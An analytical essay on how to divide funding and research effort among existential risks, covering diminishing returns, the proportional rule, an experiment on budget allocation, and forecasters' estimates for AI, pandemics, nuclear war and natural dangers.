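The dispute is still open. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that critics have also disputed the alternative explanations, and that the various measures of research productivity don't rise and fall together. The long record of whole fields is probably the most relevant evidence for dividing effort among risks, and it fits values of η around 1. The patent studies are a good reason not to treat that value as established.

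### What funders assume

Funders have to allocate money before economists agree on how quickly returns fall. Oehlsen (2024) explains in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, tries to make marginal returns equal across its causes. To do this, it has to assume how quickly returns fall in each one. Its spreadsheet for this purpose gives each set of opportunities a constant exponent, η. Open Philanthropy has used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell's charities and assumes logarithmic returns for its own grants by default.

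*Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) gives the reason for treating GiveWell differently. It describes two hypothetical charities, one that distributes bednets and one that studies malaria treatments, each of which receives two extra grants of $10 million. The second bednet grant achieves about 91 percent as much as the first, because the charity can expand to a new area. The second research grant achieves only a quarter as much as the first, because there may not be enough specialists to hire.

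These invented figures fit very different values of the exponent η. If the research charity had no money before the grants, they imply an η of about 0.7, but if it already had $10 million, they imply about 2.5. For bednets, the values are about 0.07 and 0.18. The example is good evidence that research scales less easily than bednets, but not that returns to research are logarithmic. A shortage of specialists is also partly temporary, since a funder can pay to train more.

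In principle, a funder could estimate η from the range of projects it might support, because the exponent depends on how many mediocre opportunities there are for each excellent one. If η were 0.375, a funder willing to accept projects half as good per dollar could spend more than six times as much. Other donors complicate the estimate. If they have already funded the best projects, the remaining ones may all be about equally good, and returns will fall slowly until those are funded too.

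At GiveWell's exponent, a risk ten times as large as another should receive about 460 times the effort, compared with 100 times at η = 0.5 and 10 times at η = 1. A funder who applied GiveWell's exponent to existential risks would give almost no effort to the smaller ones.

Choosing the wrong exponent wastes less than these ratios suggest, provided the planner errs towards proportional shares. With the same risks of 10, 3 and 1 points, proportional shares waste the equivalent of 7 percent of the budget if η is really 0.5, and 11 percent if it is 0.375. The opposite mistake wastes more. If returns are really logarithmic, a planner who assumes an η of 0.5 wastes 17 percent, and one who assumes 0.375 wastes about a third, because the smallest risk then receives almost nothing. A planner who can't tell which exponent is right therefore has a good reason to stay fairly close to proportional shares.

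### Are fields devoted to existential risk still young?

Wagner-Döbler's result would favour the largest risks if all the fields were young, but their ages differ. AI safety research is recent and has grown quickly, so it is the most plausible candidate for the square-root case. It may also stay young for longer than most fields, because new kinds of AI system raise new problems and make some earlier work obsolete. Pandemic research relies on the mature sciences of virology and epidemiology, although work on engineered pandemics is newer. People have studied how to prevent nuclear war since the 1940s.

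The best division of researchers between young and mature fields doesn't always favour the young ones. Suppose η is 0.5 for the 10-point risk, which is the young field, and 1 for the other two, and that one more researcher would be equally useful on any of them when they have 100, 30 and 10 researchers. With 1,400 researchers, the best division is about 1,258, 106 and 35, so the young field gets more than its proportional share of 1,000. With 14 researchers, it is about 5, 7 and 2, so the young field gets half its proportional share of 10. When returns fall slowly as effort grows, they also rise slowly as effort shrinks, so the first few researchers are less valuable in the young field than in the mature ones.

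Nobody has measured a returns curve for any field devoted to existential risk as a whole. Doing so would require a record of effort, a record of results and some confidence that the effort caused the results. Cotton-Barratt illustrates the calculation with medical research. If spending grows by 3 percent a year and research adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade, each 3 percent increase in spending adds 0.6 months, and each doubling adds about 14 months.

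Existential risks have no record of results. Doctors can count deaths from heart disease every year, but no existential catastrophe has happened, so estimates of its probability rest on judgement. Those estimates may change because of new information about the danger, not because research has reduced it. Researchers could count papers, treaties or vaccines instead, but they would still have to guess how much each one lowers the risk. The record of effort is also poor, because much of the relevant work isn't labelled as existential risk research.

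Asteroids are the closest to an exception, since astronomers can count the ones they have found and estimate how many remain. But these counts don't measure progress in deflecting asteroids. Searching the sky is also repetitive work, so even a good curve of the returns to asteroid surveys would reveal little about the returns to research on AI or engineered pandemics.

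## An experiment on how people divide a budget among existential risks

Without measured returns curves, people who divide money among existential risks have to rely partly on intuition. Elga and colleagues tested that intuition by calculating the best division of a budget in a simple model and giving the same problem to 2,072 people. On average, the participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

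### The model

Humanity has to survive every existential risk. If the risks are independent, its overall chance of survival is therefore the product of its chances of surviving each one. The model describes each risk by two numbers. The baseline survival chance, s, is the probability that humanity survives the risk if none of the budget goes to it. The addressability, a, is the amount by which that probability would rise if the whole budget did. Returns are linear, so half the budget brings half the rise, and even the whole budget can't remove a risk completely. If v is the fraction of the budget that each risk receives, the planner has to maximise

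(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃).

Because the chances of surviving each catastrophe are multiplied together, a small improvement is valuable where survival is unlikely. In an example from the paper, humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 percent chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6 percent. Raising the first chance from 4 to 9 percent multiplies the chance of surviving both by 2.25, to 3.6 percent. Raising the second from 40 to 80 percent only doubles the chance of surviving both, to 3.2 percent, although the improvement is eight times as large in percentage points.

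If humanity has a chance s of surviving a risk without any spending, and spending the whole budget on that risk adds a to the chance, then the spending multiplies the chance by 1 + a ÷ s. The first dollar should therefore go to the risk with the smallest s ÷ a. Elga and colleagues call this ratio "complacency", because it is high when humanity will probably survive the risk anyway or when money does little to help.

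With the budget set to 1, spending v on a risk raises its ratio from s ÷ a to s ÷ a + v. The planner should spend on the risk with the lowest ratio until it equals the second lowest, then on both equally until they reach the third. This is like Chiani's water, which fills the deepest part of an uneven container first. If k risks receive money, the best share for each of them is

v = 1 ÷ k + (average s ÷ a of the funded risks) − (its own s ÷ a).

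If each improvement in the example would take the whole budget, the ratios are 0.04 ÷ 0.05 = 0.8 and 0.40 ÷ 0.40 = 1. The best division is then 60 percent for the first risk and 40 percent for the second. This raises the chance of surviving both to 3.9 percent, which is higher than if the whole budget went to either risk.

### When a second risk deserves money

Spending the whole budget on one risk raises its ratio by 1, so a second risk should receive money only if its ratio exceeds the lowest ratio by less than 1. This condition is hard to meet when humanity will probably survive both risks and the budget can do little to change the odds.

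For example, if one risk has s = 0.90 and a = 0.02 and another has s = 0.97 and a = 0.01, their ratios are 45 and 97, so the first should receive the whole budget. Overall survival then rises from 87.3 to 89.2 percent, while an even split would raise it only to 88.7 percent. A split would be best only if the second risk's addressability were between about 2.11 and 2.20 percentage points. Below that range all the money should go to the first risk, and above it all should go to the second.

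Baseline survival has little influence on such choices. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga compared making the same small improvement to a 90 percent survival chance and to a 99 percent one. Improving the lower chance produces a 10 percent larger gain in overall survival, or about 24 percent larger if the lower chance is 80 percent. Elga agreed with a reader that the effect is modest when humanity has a better than 90 percent chance of surviving each risk, and said that Ord had made a similar point in an appendix to *The Precipice*.

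### How people divided the money

For the first experiment, in November 2023, Elga and colleagues recruited 1,199 Americans through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies. They analysed the answers of the 783 who finished and passed an attention check. Each participant played the director of an organisation devoted to reducing existential risk, with a hypothetical 100 million dollars to divide among three projects. The instructions gave the probability of each disaster and the amount by which investment would reduce it. The goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three disasters would happen.

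Each participant completed 6 of 120 tasks, so each task received about 39 answers. The researchers drew the values of s and a at random and kept a set of tasks whose best divisions ranged from nearly everything on one risk to roughly equal shares.

This gave the experiment variety, but it also produced some desperate situations. Splitting the money is best when the ratios s ÷ a are close together. Ratios drawn at random are most likely to be close when they are small, and a small ratio usually means a low chance of survival that the budget could greatly improve. In the paper's example task, the chances of disaster are 98, 91 and 57 percent. A reader who replied to Elga's post calculated that humanity would start with less than a 0.1 percent chance of survival. Few people think the real situation is that bad, so the results are better evidence about how people handle multiplied probabilities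 than about how they would divide an actual budget.

The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 when one risk receives everything and about 1.10 when all three receive equal amounts. The best divisions had an average entropy of 0.83, the same as a split of 68, 22 and 10 million dollars. The participants' divisions averaged 1.03, the same as a split of 50, 30 and 20 million.

Part of this difference may come from averaging. If half the participants gave everything to one risk and the other half gave everything to another, the average would be an even split that nobody chose. Elga and colleagues describe a bias in the participants' mean allocations, so individuals may have divided the budget somewhat less evenly than the figure of 1.03 implies.

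Participants did give more money to risks with higher addressability, as they should, but they responded only weakly to baseline survival. To measure this, the researchers fitted a simple heuristic to the answers. It gives each risk a score,

score = β₁ × (its share of total addressability) − β₂ × (its share of total baseline survival),

and divides the budget in proportion to e raised to that score. The values that best fit the participants' answers were 2.39 for β₁ and 0.97 for β₂. To come as close as possible to the best divisions, the values would have to be 2.98 and 3.63. So people responded to addressability about 80 percent as strongly as they should have, but to baseline survival only about 27 percent as strongly.

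The following invented task shows how much this can matter. All three risks have an addressability of 30 percentage points and differ only in baseline survival.

| Baseline survival chance | Best division | Division by the heuristic fitted to participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $83 million | $41 million |
| 30 percent | $17 million | $33 million |
| 50 percent | $0 | $26 million |

The best division raises overall survival from 1.5 to 6.1 percent. The heuristic raises it to 5.1 percent, only slightly better than the 4.8 percent from equal shares.

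The heuristic's divisions had a correlation of 0.84 with the participants' average answers, compared with 0.74 for the best divisions. The heuristic has two adjustable numbers, which help it fit, but it still fit better after a correction for this. That doesn't prove people think this way. The researchers also considered whether participants had misunderstood the goal and tried to maximise the sum of the survival chances. Someone doing so would put all the money on the risk with the highest addressability, and the answers didn't follow that pattern.

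### Presenting the problem differently

People may have neglected baseline survival because s ÷ a is awkward to calculate. In January 2024 Elga and colleagues gave the same 120 tasks to new participants in two other forms. A group of 797 saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of suffering it. Another 492 saw the chance of avoiding each disaster and the factor by which spending the whole budget on preventing that disaster would multiply this chance. For the catastrophes with survival chances of 4 and 40 percent, the factors would be 2.25 and 2. Ranking the risks by these factors gives the correct order, but the factors don't directly show how much each risk should receive.

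Neither form helped. The correlation between average answers and best divisions was 0.52 in both groups, lower than in the first experiment, and the fitted weight on baseline survival fell from 0.97 to 0.34 in one group and 0.40 in the other. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people, since 59 percent of those who saw them failed the attention check, compared with about 34 percent in the other groups. The remaining 492 participants were probably better than average at following the instructions, but they still did no better.

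Elga and colleagues report that the form of presentation made no significant difference, but one of their tests could not have detected one. It compared the average share across all tasks and risks, which is always one third because the three shares in a task add up to the whole budget. They also ran a regression that allows for this constraint and found no significant effect. The new forms may still have made the answers worse, given the lower correlations.

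They advise against presenting projects one at a time. A list of how much each project reduces its own risk per dollar can lead people to choose as they would in a supermarket, where comparing prices per ounce works well. But when the chances of surviving each risk multiply, a project's value depends on all the other risks. They recommend that decision-makers instead compare complete divisions of the budget, each labelled with its effect on the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, so that the calculation is done before anyone has to choose. The advice is sensible, but the experiments didn't test it.

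### Even splitting in savings plans and companies

Investors also tend to divide money evenly. Thaler and Benartzi (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, found that some people saving for retirement divide their contributions equally among the funds their plan offers. They call this the 1/n strategy. A saver who does this in a plan with many share funds and few bond funds will hold mostly shares, whatever risk they want to take. But records of more than 570,000 savers in 639 plans show that people tended to choose a few funds, usually fewer than four, and split their money equally among those, regardless of how many the plan offered.

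People may also divide a single purchase differently from everything they own. *Naïve Buying Diversification and Narrow Framing by Individual Investors* (Gathergood, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2019) found that investors who buy several stocks on one day often spend the same amount on each, but very few keep equal amounts of all their stocks. Similarly, a foundation could split each year's grants evenly among risks without noticing that its total spending, or the world's, is far from even.

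Professionals show a similar tendency toward even splits. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) used it in *Corporate Capital Allocation* to explain why companies with several businesses move money from divisions that do well to divisions that do poorly. But an even split may be deliberate. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* attributes relatively even splits partly to companies using capital as a credible signal internally. A funder might likewise keep paying for a small research area to assure its staff that the work will continue, even if the money would reduce more risk elsewhere.

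### The worst-first heuristic

Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022), in *The Worst-First Heuristic*, found what looks like the opposite mistake. Their nine experiments, with 3,653 participants, studied situations where success requires two independent events. If one event has a 20 percent chance and the other 40 percent, the chance of success is 8 percent. Adding 15 percentage points to the lower chance or 30 to the higher one raises the chance of success to 14 percent, so the two improvements are equally good.

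People nevertheless preferred to improve the lower chance. In the first study, participants could raise their chance of a small cash bonus by repeatedly typing two letters. They agreed to do so 59 percent of the time when typing would raise the chance of the less likely event, and 49 percent of the time when it would raise the chance of the more likely one, although the effort and the overall benefit were the same. In the second study, they still favoured the less likely event, even though raising the chance of the other would have helped them more. Of 67 managers who read about a company developing two essential parts for a self-driving car, 87 percent chose to help the team that was less likely to finish on time.

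Lewis and colleagues attribute this to a worst-first heuristic, in which people judge an improvement mainly by its effect on the biggest obstacle. Feiler told the Tuck School of Business, where he teaches, that participants are right to think an extra percentage point is worth more on the weaker link, but that they use this logic "like a sledgehammer". Participants who failed the attention checks were more likely to make the cruder mistake of choosing the larger percentage-point improvement.

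Lewis and colleagues warn that policymakers who use this heuristic may neglect threats that seem less severe but are more tractable. The Princeton results suggest that policymakers would instead spend too little on the most severe threats. The two findings may be compatible, because the tasks differ. Someone who slightly favours the worst risk will choose it every time when they can make only one improvement. If asked to divide 100 million dollars among three risks, the same person might give the worst risk 41 million, which is the largest share but still far too little. Giving the same participants both kinds of task would test this explanation.

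Following the advice to show people the overall result may not be enough to remove their urge to deal with the worst problem first. In one of the worst-first studies, participants still preferred to improve the weaker link when they could see the final chance of success. Both options gave the same overall chance, so this preference did no harm, and clear totals might still prevent serious mistakes.

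### Proportional shares when survival chances multiply

The participants' instructions described linear returns, so the experiment didn't test Ord's proportional rule, which assumes logarithmic ones. Diminishing returns would make more even divisions correct in many of the tasks. People who are used to diminishing returns may have divided the money more evenly out of habit, although Elga and colleagues say the reasons for the participants' choices remain unclear. The researchers want to repeat the experiment with policymakers before making stronger recommendations, since members of the public don't usually divide such budgets. The results are a reason to calculate shares instead of trusting intuition, but they can't show which calculation is right.

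An earlier informal model multiplies the chances of surviving each risk but also assumes diminishing returns on the effort spent on each. In its example, humanity faces three risks, with survival chances of 80, 90 and 90 percent. Cutting the largest risk from 20 to 10 percent raises overall survival from 64.8 to 72.9 percent, while eliminating one of the smaller risks raises it to 72 percent. Halving a large risk is also likely to be easier than eliminating a small one, which strengthens the case for working on the largest. Without evidence that the risks differ, the model supports dividing a large budget roughly evenly, as the proportional rule does for risks of equal size.

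With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, effort should be proportional to each risk's odds, r ÷ (1 − r), where r is its probability. For independent risks of 10, 3 and 1 percent, the best division of 140 researchers is about 102, 28 and 9, compared with 100, 30 and 10 if they were divided in proportion to probability. For risks of 90 and 10 percent, the larger should receive 81 times as much effort as the smaller, although it is only nine times as probable. Their contributions to total risk have the same ratio, so Ord's wording already accounts for the way the chances of surviving each risk multiply.

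For small risks, size matters mainly because a larger risk leaves more to remove. If some amount of effort would remove a tenth of any one of the three risks, it would raise the chance of surviving that risk by 1, 0.3 or 0.1 percentage points. These gains differ by a factor of ten, while the baseline survival chances range only from 90 to 99 percent. A planner who almost ignored baseline survival, as the participants did, would lose very little here, provided the estimates of addressability were right.

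The calculation changes if the risks aren't independent. In the example with survival chances of 4 and 40 percent, if humanity would survive the second catastrophe whenever it survived the first, its overall chance of survival would be 4 percent. Raising the chance of surviving the second to 80 percent wouldn't change that, but raising the chance of surviving the first to 9 percent could raise the overall chance to 9 percent. Strong positive correlation can therefore justify spending even more on the worst risk than the model recommends.

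## Estimates of each risk, actual spending, and where the next unit of effort should go

The proportional rule requires an estimate for every risk. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives his own judgement of the chance that each risk will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The table shows how the rule would divide a $1 billion budget if his estimates were right.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | Share of effort | Part of $1 billion |
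|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 53% | $527 million |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 18% | $176 million |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 | 18% | $176 million |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 | 11% | $105 million |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | $5.3 million |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | $5.3 million |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | $5.3 million |
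| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | $530,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | $530,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | $5,300 |

Asteroids would get about a month of one astronomer's salary. Exploding stars, with an estimated risk of 1 in a billion, would get $5. Since no useful team costs so little, funders would in practice have to spend either nothing on such risks or far more than the proportional share.

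The estimates add up to 19 percent, a little more than Ord's total of 1 in 6, partly because an existential catastrophe can happen only once. If the risks are independent, correcting for this would raise AI's share to about 55 percent and hardly change the others.

Ord intends the figures only to show the right order of magnitude, and warns that each could easily be three times higher or lower. AI's share of the money would fall to 27 percent, the same as for engineered pandemics, if its risk were a third of his estimate, and rise to 77 percent if its risk were three times his estimate.

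*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post from 2020, describes a factor of three as a surprisingly small margin of uncertainty, because someone could study these risks for a decade and still be unsure of the order of magnitude. The post also raises the question of what "unaligned AI" includes. Ord focuses on a system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions a gradual transfer of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of powerful ones. If his 10 percent excludes these other dangers and they would add 5 points, AI's share should be about 63 percent.

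More than a quarter of the budget would go to the "unforeseen" and "other" categories. The "other" category includes nanotechnology, lasting dystopias and dangerous scientific experiments. Nobody can specialize in unforeseen dangers, so the post suggests general work such as research on priorities and better decision-making in institutions. Because this work helps against several risks at once, it is hard to assign to a single row of the table.

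### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from a larger group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) estimated the chances of various disasters. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons, tried to persuade each other, and could win money for good forecasts and explanations. The organisers asked about pathogens in a separate survey because they thought public discussion of them might help someone cause harm.

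Hadshar and the institute list the superforecasters' median estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100 beside Ord's. The next table applies the rule to both sets of estimates for the five risks they have in common.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | Share | Superforecasters' estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 74% | 0.38% | 81% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 25% | 0.01% | 2% |
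| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.074% | 16% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.0018% | 0.4% |
| Other natural dangers, such as asteroids | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.0043% | 0.9% |

The superforecasters thought extinction from AI was far less likely than Ord thought existential catastrophe from AI was, yet AI would receive a slightly larger share of funding under their estimates than under his. The shares for engineered pathogens and nuclear war would change more. Of $1 billion for these five dangers, engineered pathogens would receive $21 million instead of $248 million, and nuclear war $157 million instead of $7 million.

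The comparison is rough because the tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000, while Ord also counts permanent collapse and lasting dystopia, and his period runs until 2120. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1 percent, about twice the sum of the five figures. The institute asked about the total separately, and medians from separate questions needn't add up.

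The experts were more worried than the superforecasters. Their median estimates were 3 percent for extinction from AI and 0.55 percent for extinction from nuclear war, each between seven and eight times the superforecasters' figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' median for extinction from any cause as 6 percent. Although the two groups disagree strongly about the amount of danger, their estimates imply almost the same division of effort. A planner dividing money between AI and nuclear war in proportion to risk would give AI about 85 percent using the experts' figures and 84 percent using the superforecasters'.

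The division of money depends more on the kind of disaster considered than on whose forecasts are used. The tournament also asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters put the chance of such a catastrophe at 4 percent for nuclear war, 2.13 percent for AI and 1.8 percent for pathogens. Dividing the money in proportion to those figures would give half to nuclear war and just over a quarter to AI. The rule for existential risks excludes most such disasters, but many funders of this work also want to prevent them.

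The answers varied widely around the medians. Leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of answers on extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37 percent. If the other four risks are held at the superforecasters' medians, AI's share of the budget would range from a tenth of 1 percent to almost all of it. Individual forecasters differ less about the shares than this implies, because those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war.

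The spread also affects which average a planner should use. With logarithmic returns, the expected benefit of work on a risk depends on the risk's expected size, so a planner who considers every forecaster equally credible should use the mean. For AI, the highest 5% of answers would alone add more than 1.5 percentage points to the mean, about four times the superforecasters' median. But the mean gives a few people a lot of influence, and some participants later complained about careless answers, such as a higher probability for an event by 2030 than for the same event by 2050. The median is less affected by careless answers but gives too little weight to well-informed pessimists.

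### Estimates from 2026

In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a meeting for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent, the mean was 34 percent, and the answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

The question covered all causes together, so the answers alone don't give each cause's share of the risk. Someone who accepted 25 percent as the total and kept Ord's figures for everything except AI would attribute about 16 percentage points to AI, or 64 percent of the total. That is well within the range Ord's caveat allows.

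The respondents had already chosen to devote their careers to these risks, so their estimates are probably higher than those of experts in general. One critic said that the invitations favoured a single school of thought and that attendees had received memos advocating some of its priorities. The organisers agreed that the group leaned towards that school but thought the memos had little influence, since many attendees probably answered before reading them.

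Some respondents also separated disempowerment from extinction. In the discussion of the results, one AI safety researcher put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. He mostly agreed with a colleague who thought a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these estimates imply an extinction risk of about 9 percent. A planner who counts only extinction would therefore put the risk from AI at about a quarter of the figure used by one who counts every takeover as an existential catastrophe.

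### Why nobody can check the estimates directly

Nobody can check forecasts of existential catastrophe against a long record of outcomes, as weather forecasters can by counting how often it rained when they gave a 70 percent chance. There are very few such forecasts, their outcomes won't be known for decades, and nobody will be left to score them if humanity dies out.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Accurate forecasters join separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The organisers can score these predictions within days. If the teams can't collude, each member's best strategy should be to think carefully about the question and assume the others will do the same. Karger and colleagues call this a silver standard and advise treating it warily, because it measures agreement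 with thoughtful people rather than with the facts.

For its long-range questions, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24 percent. Both are far below the medians of their whole groups, though the top fifth of experts is only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

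Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 short-range ones now have answers, but these give little help in choosing between the experts and the superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy had no significant correlation with views on long-term risk.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7 percent to the results AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts had given 24.6 percent. One of these results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely.

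These mistakes are a reason to adjust the shares, even though they don't reveal the true risk. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. If AGI is arriving sooner than the superforecasters assumed, their answers imply a higher risk. Using 1 percent for AI and leaving the other four risks unchanged would raise AI's share from 81 to 92 percent.

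The wording of questions can also have a large effect on estimates. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when people saw examples of odds instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who think about probabilities more often. But the background material on AI given to participants listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 percent, which may have pulled the experts towards that figure.

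*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side of the disagreement materially changed the other's views during four months of argument, even though persuasive participants could earn money. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant thought written discussion was a poor format for such complicated questions and would have preferred calls.

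### The largest risks are the hardest to analyse

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has pointed out that people who study existential risk tend to worry most about the dangers that are hardest to analyse. Climate scientists have testable models and a record of past temperature changes, while people who study advanced AI have to rely on analogies, abstract arguments and observations of systems that may differ greatly from future ones. Ord himself calls the case for AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book".

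In Garfinkel's explanation, someone who first hears about a possible danger may reasonably start with something like a 10 percent chance that it will lead to an existential catastrophe by default. There is perhaps a 90 percent chance that understanding the danger much better would make people less worried. Estimates therefore usually fall for the dangers that researchers can come to understand that well, and stay near 10 percent for the rest.

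Suppose five dangers each start with an estimated risk of 10 percent. Researchers analyse four of them thoroughly and reduce each estimate to 0.1 percent, but can't make progress on the fifth. The rule would then give the fifth danger 96 percent of the effort, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

Garfinkel doesn't think this is irrational. A planner who can't rule out a serious danger should worry about it more than about dangers that analysis has shown to be small, even while expecting that a clearer view would probably be reassuring. This fits the proportional rule, which uses the best estimate available now. The largest share is then also the one most likely to change, so the planner should spend part of it on finding out how large the danger is, and be careful about hard-to-reverse commitments.

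The same pattern would appear if the estimates were right. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for a very long time, which shows that natural risks are small and makes them easier to estimate. New technologies have no such record, and some may be more dangerous. Garfinkel's point is therefore stronger evidence that the AI estimate is unstable than that it is too high.

### How informed people would divide the money

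Participants in the 2022 tournament also answered three questions about resources, at the start and again after the end. They divided an additional $10,000 among the risks, then the time of 100 new researchers who could work in any field. Finally, they divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody spent anything on preventing catastrophes.

Hadshar reports that experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest amount in every case but one. The exception came after the tournament, when the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk than to AI. The suggested explanation is that they thought nuclear risk deserved more in total, but that the next $10,000 should go to AI because it was underfunded in the real world.

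That explanation fits the difference between the world portfolio and the next unit of effort, but the wording of the questions may also matter. The $10,000 question was about existential risk, and the $50 billion question was about catastrophic risk. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. If they had applied the proportional rule to each question separately, they would have put AI first for the $10,000 and nuclear war first for the $50 billion, whatever they believed about current spending.

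The February 2026 questionnaire asked respondents how current effort should change, mostly within AI, on a scale from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2). Work to prevent people from using AI to seize power had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more of it. Work on AI systems that seize power themselves averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more of that work, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

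These answers don't show how respondents would ideally divide the budget. One reader observed that some may have imagined a growing budget and voted for more of almost everything, while others may have imagined a fixed budget, where every increase requires a cut elsewhere. A better question would ask people to divide the whole budget and then estimate how the world divides it now.

### What the world spends now

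To judge whether a risk is underfunded, a planner has to compare its size with the effort it already receives. Ord's estimates imply that AI safety is underfunded relative to nuclear risk if it receives less than 100 times as much effort. Using either group's estimates from the tournament, the threshold is about five times. Engineered pandemics should receive 33 times as much effort as nuclear risk by Ord's estimates, but about a seventh as much by the superforecasters'. Two planners could therefore look at the same spending and disagree about whether pandemic research receives too much or too little.

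Spending on different risks can be compared only if the accounts cover the same kind of work for each. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, but that total includes global health and animal welfare, so it is of little use for estimating spending on any one existential risk. Money is also an imperfect measure of effort in AI safety. At the February 2026 meeting, most attendees thought the field was short of talented people rather than funds. If they were right, doubling grants would produce much less than twice as much research until more people had the necessary skills, and the number of researchers would be a better measure of effort.

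Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45 percent of funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. When it left the field, many experts had to look for other careers. If returns are logarithmic, losing 45 percent of the funding makes the next dollar worth about 1.8 times as much. Ord also thinks the risk has grown, because the last major nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in early 2026 and a new arms race seemed likely.

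But the 45 percent refers to organisations outside government. Diplomats and officials who negotiate treaties and secure weapons may also reduce the risk. If outside organisations account for a tenth of all useful effort, MacArthur's departure reduced the total by 4.5 percent and made the next dollar worth only about 5 percent more. The case for replacing the lost grants therefore depends on whether these organisations do something that governments don't. Ord credits them with helping to persuade the US government to create the treaty that was about to expire.

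Many people in biosecurity had expected governments to spend heavily on pandemic defences after COVID-19 and then lose interest. Ord found that even the initial spending hardly happened, with disappointing amounts in Britain and worse in the United States. A comparison with climate change also suggests that pandemics receive too little. If 80,000 Hours is right that climate change receives more than ten times as much investment as engineered pandemics, and Ord is right that climate change poses a thirtieth as much existential risk, then the next dollar reduces existential risk over 300 times as much if spent on engineered pandemics rather than climate change. This assumes that the two risks are equally tractable, and it counts all climate spending as effort against existential risk, although most of that money is spent for other good reasons.

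Asteroids receive far more than their proportional share on Ord's estimates. NASA spent more than $300 million on DART, a spacecraft it crashed into a small asteroid in 2022 to change its orbit. The proportional rule would justify that amount only if the total budget for existential risks were about $57 trillion, or roughly half the world's yearly output. The mission may still have been worth the money, because an asteroid too small to threaten civilisation can destroy a city. But the comparison suggests that a donor who cares only about existential risk should give the next dollar to something else.

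### The next dollar from a single donor

If the risks are equally tractable and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does the most good when spent on the risk with the highest ratio of size to current effort. A small donation hardly changes these ratios, so all of it should go to work on one risk, as Ord advises, even though the world as a whole should fund work on many.

The donation size at which this stops being true depends on the field. In the earlier example, three risks of 6, 3 and 1 points receive $50 million, $10 million and $40 million. The second risk has the highest ratio until its funding reaches $25 million, so a donor with up to $15 million should give it everything. A donor with $60 million should give $30 million each to the first and second risks and nothing to the third. This raises the first two to $80 million and $40 million, which makes their ratios equal.

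Whether diminishing returns matter to a donor depends on the size of the donation relative to spending on the particular risk, which may be far smaller than the world's yearly output. Some people argue that nearly all donors are too small for diminishing returns to matter, because even $1 billion is only about 0.001 percent of that output.

Small donors can also overfund a risk if they don't coordinate. Suppose a hundred people each have $1 million for the same three risks and see only the current figures. Each would give to the second risk, raising its funding to $110 million, about twice what it should be. It would be best for 57 of them to give to the first risk and 43 to the second. Each person would still support only one risk, but they would need to know what the others are doing or let one fund decide for all of them.

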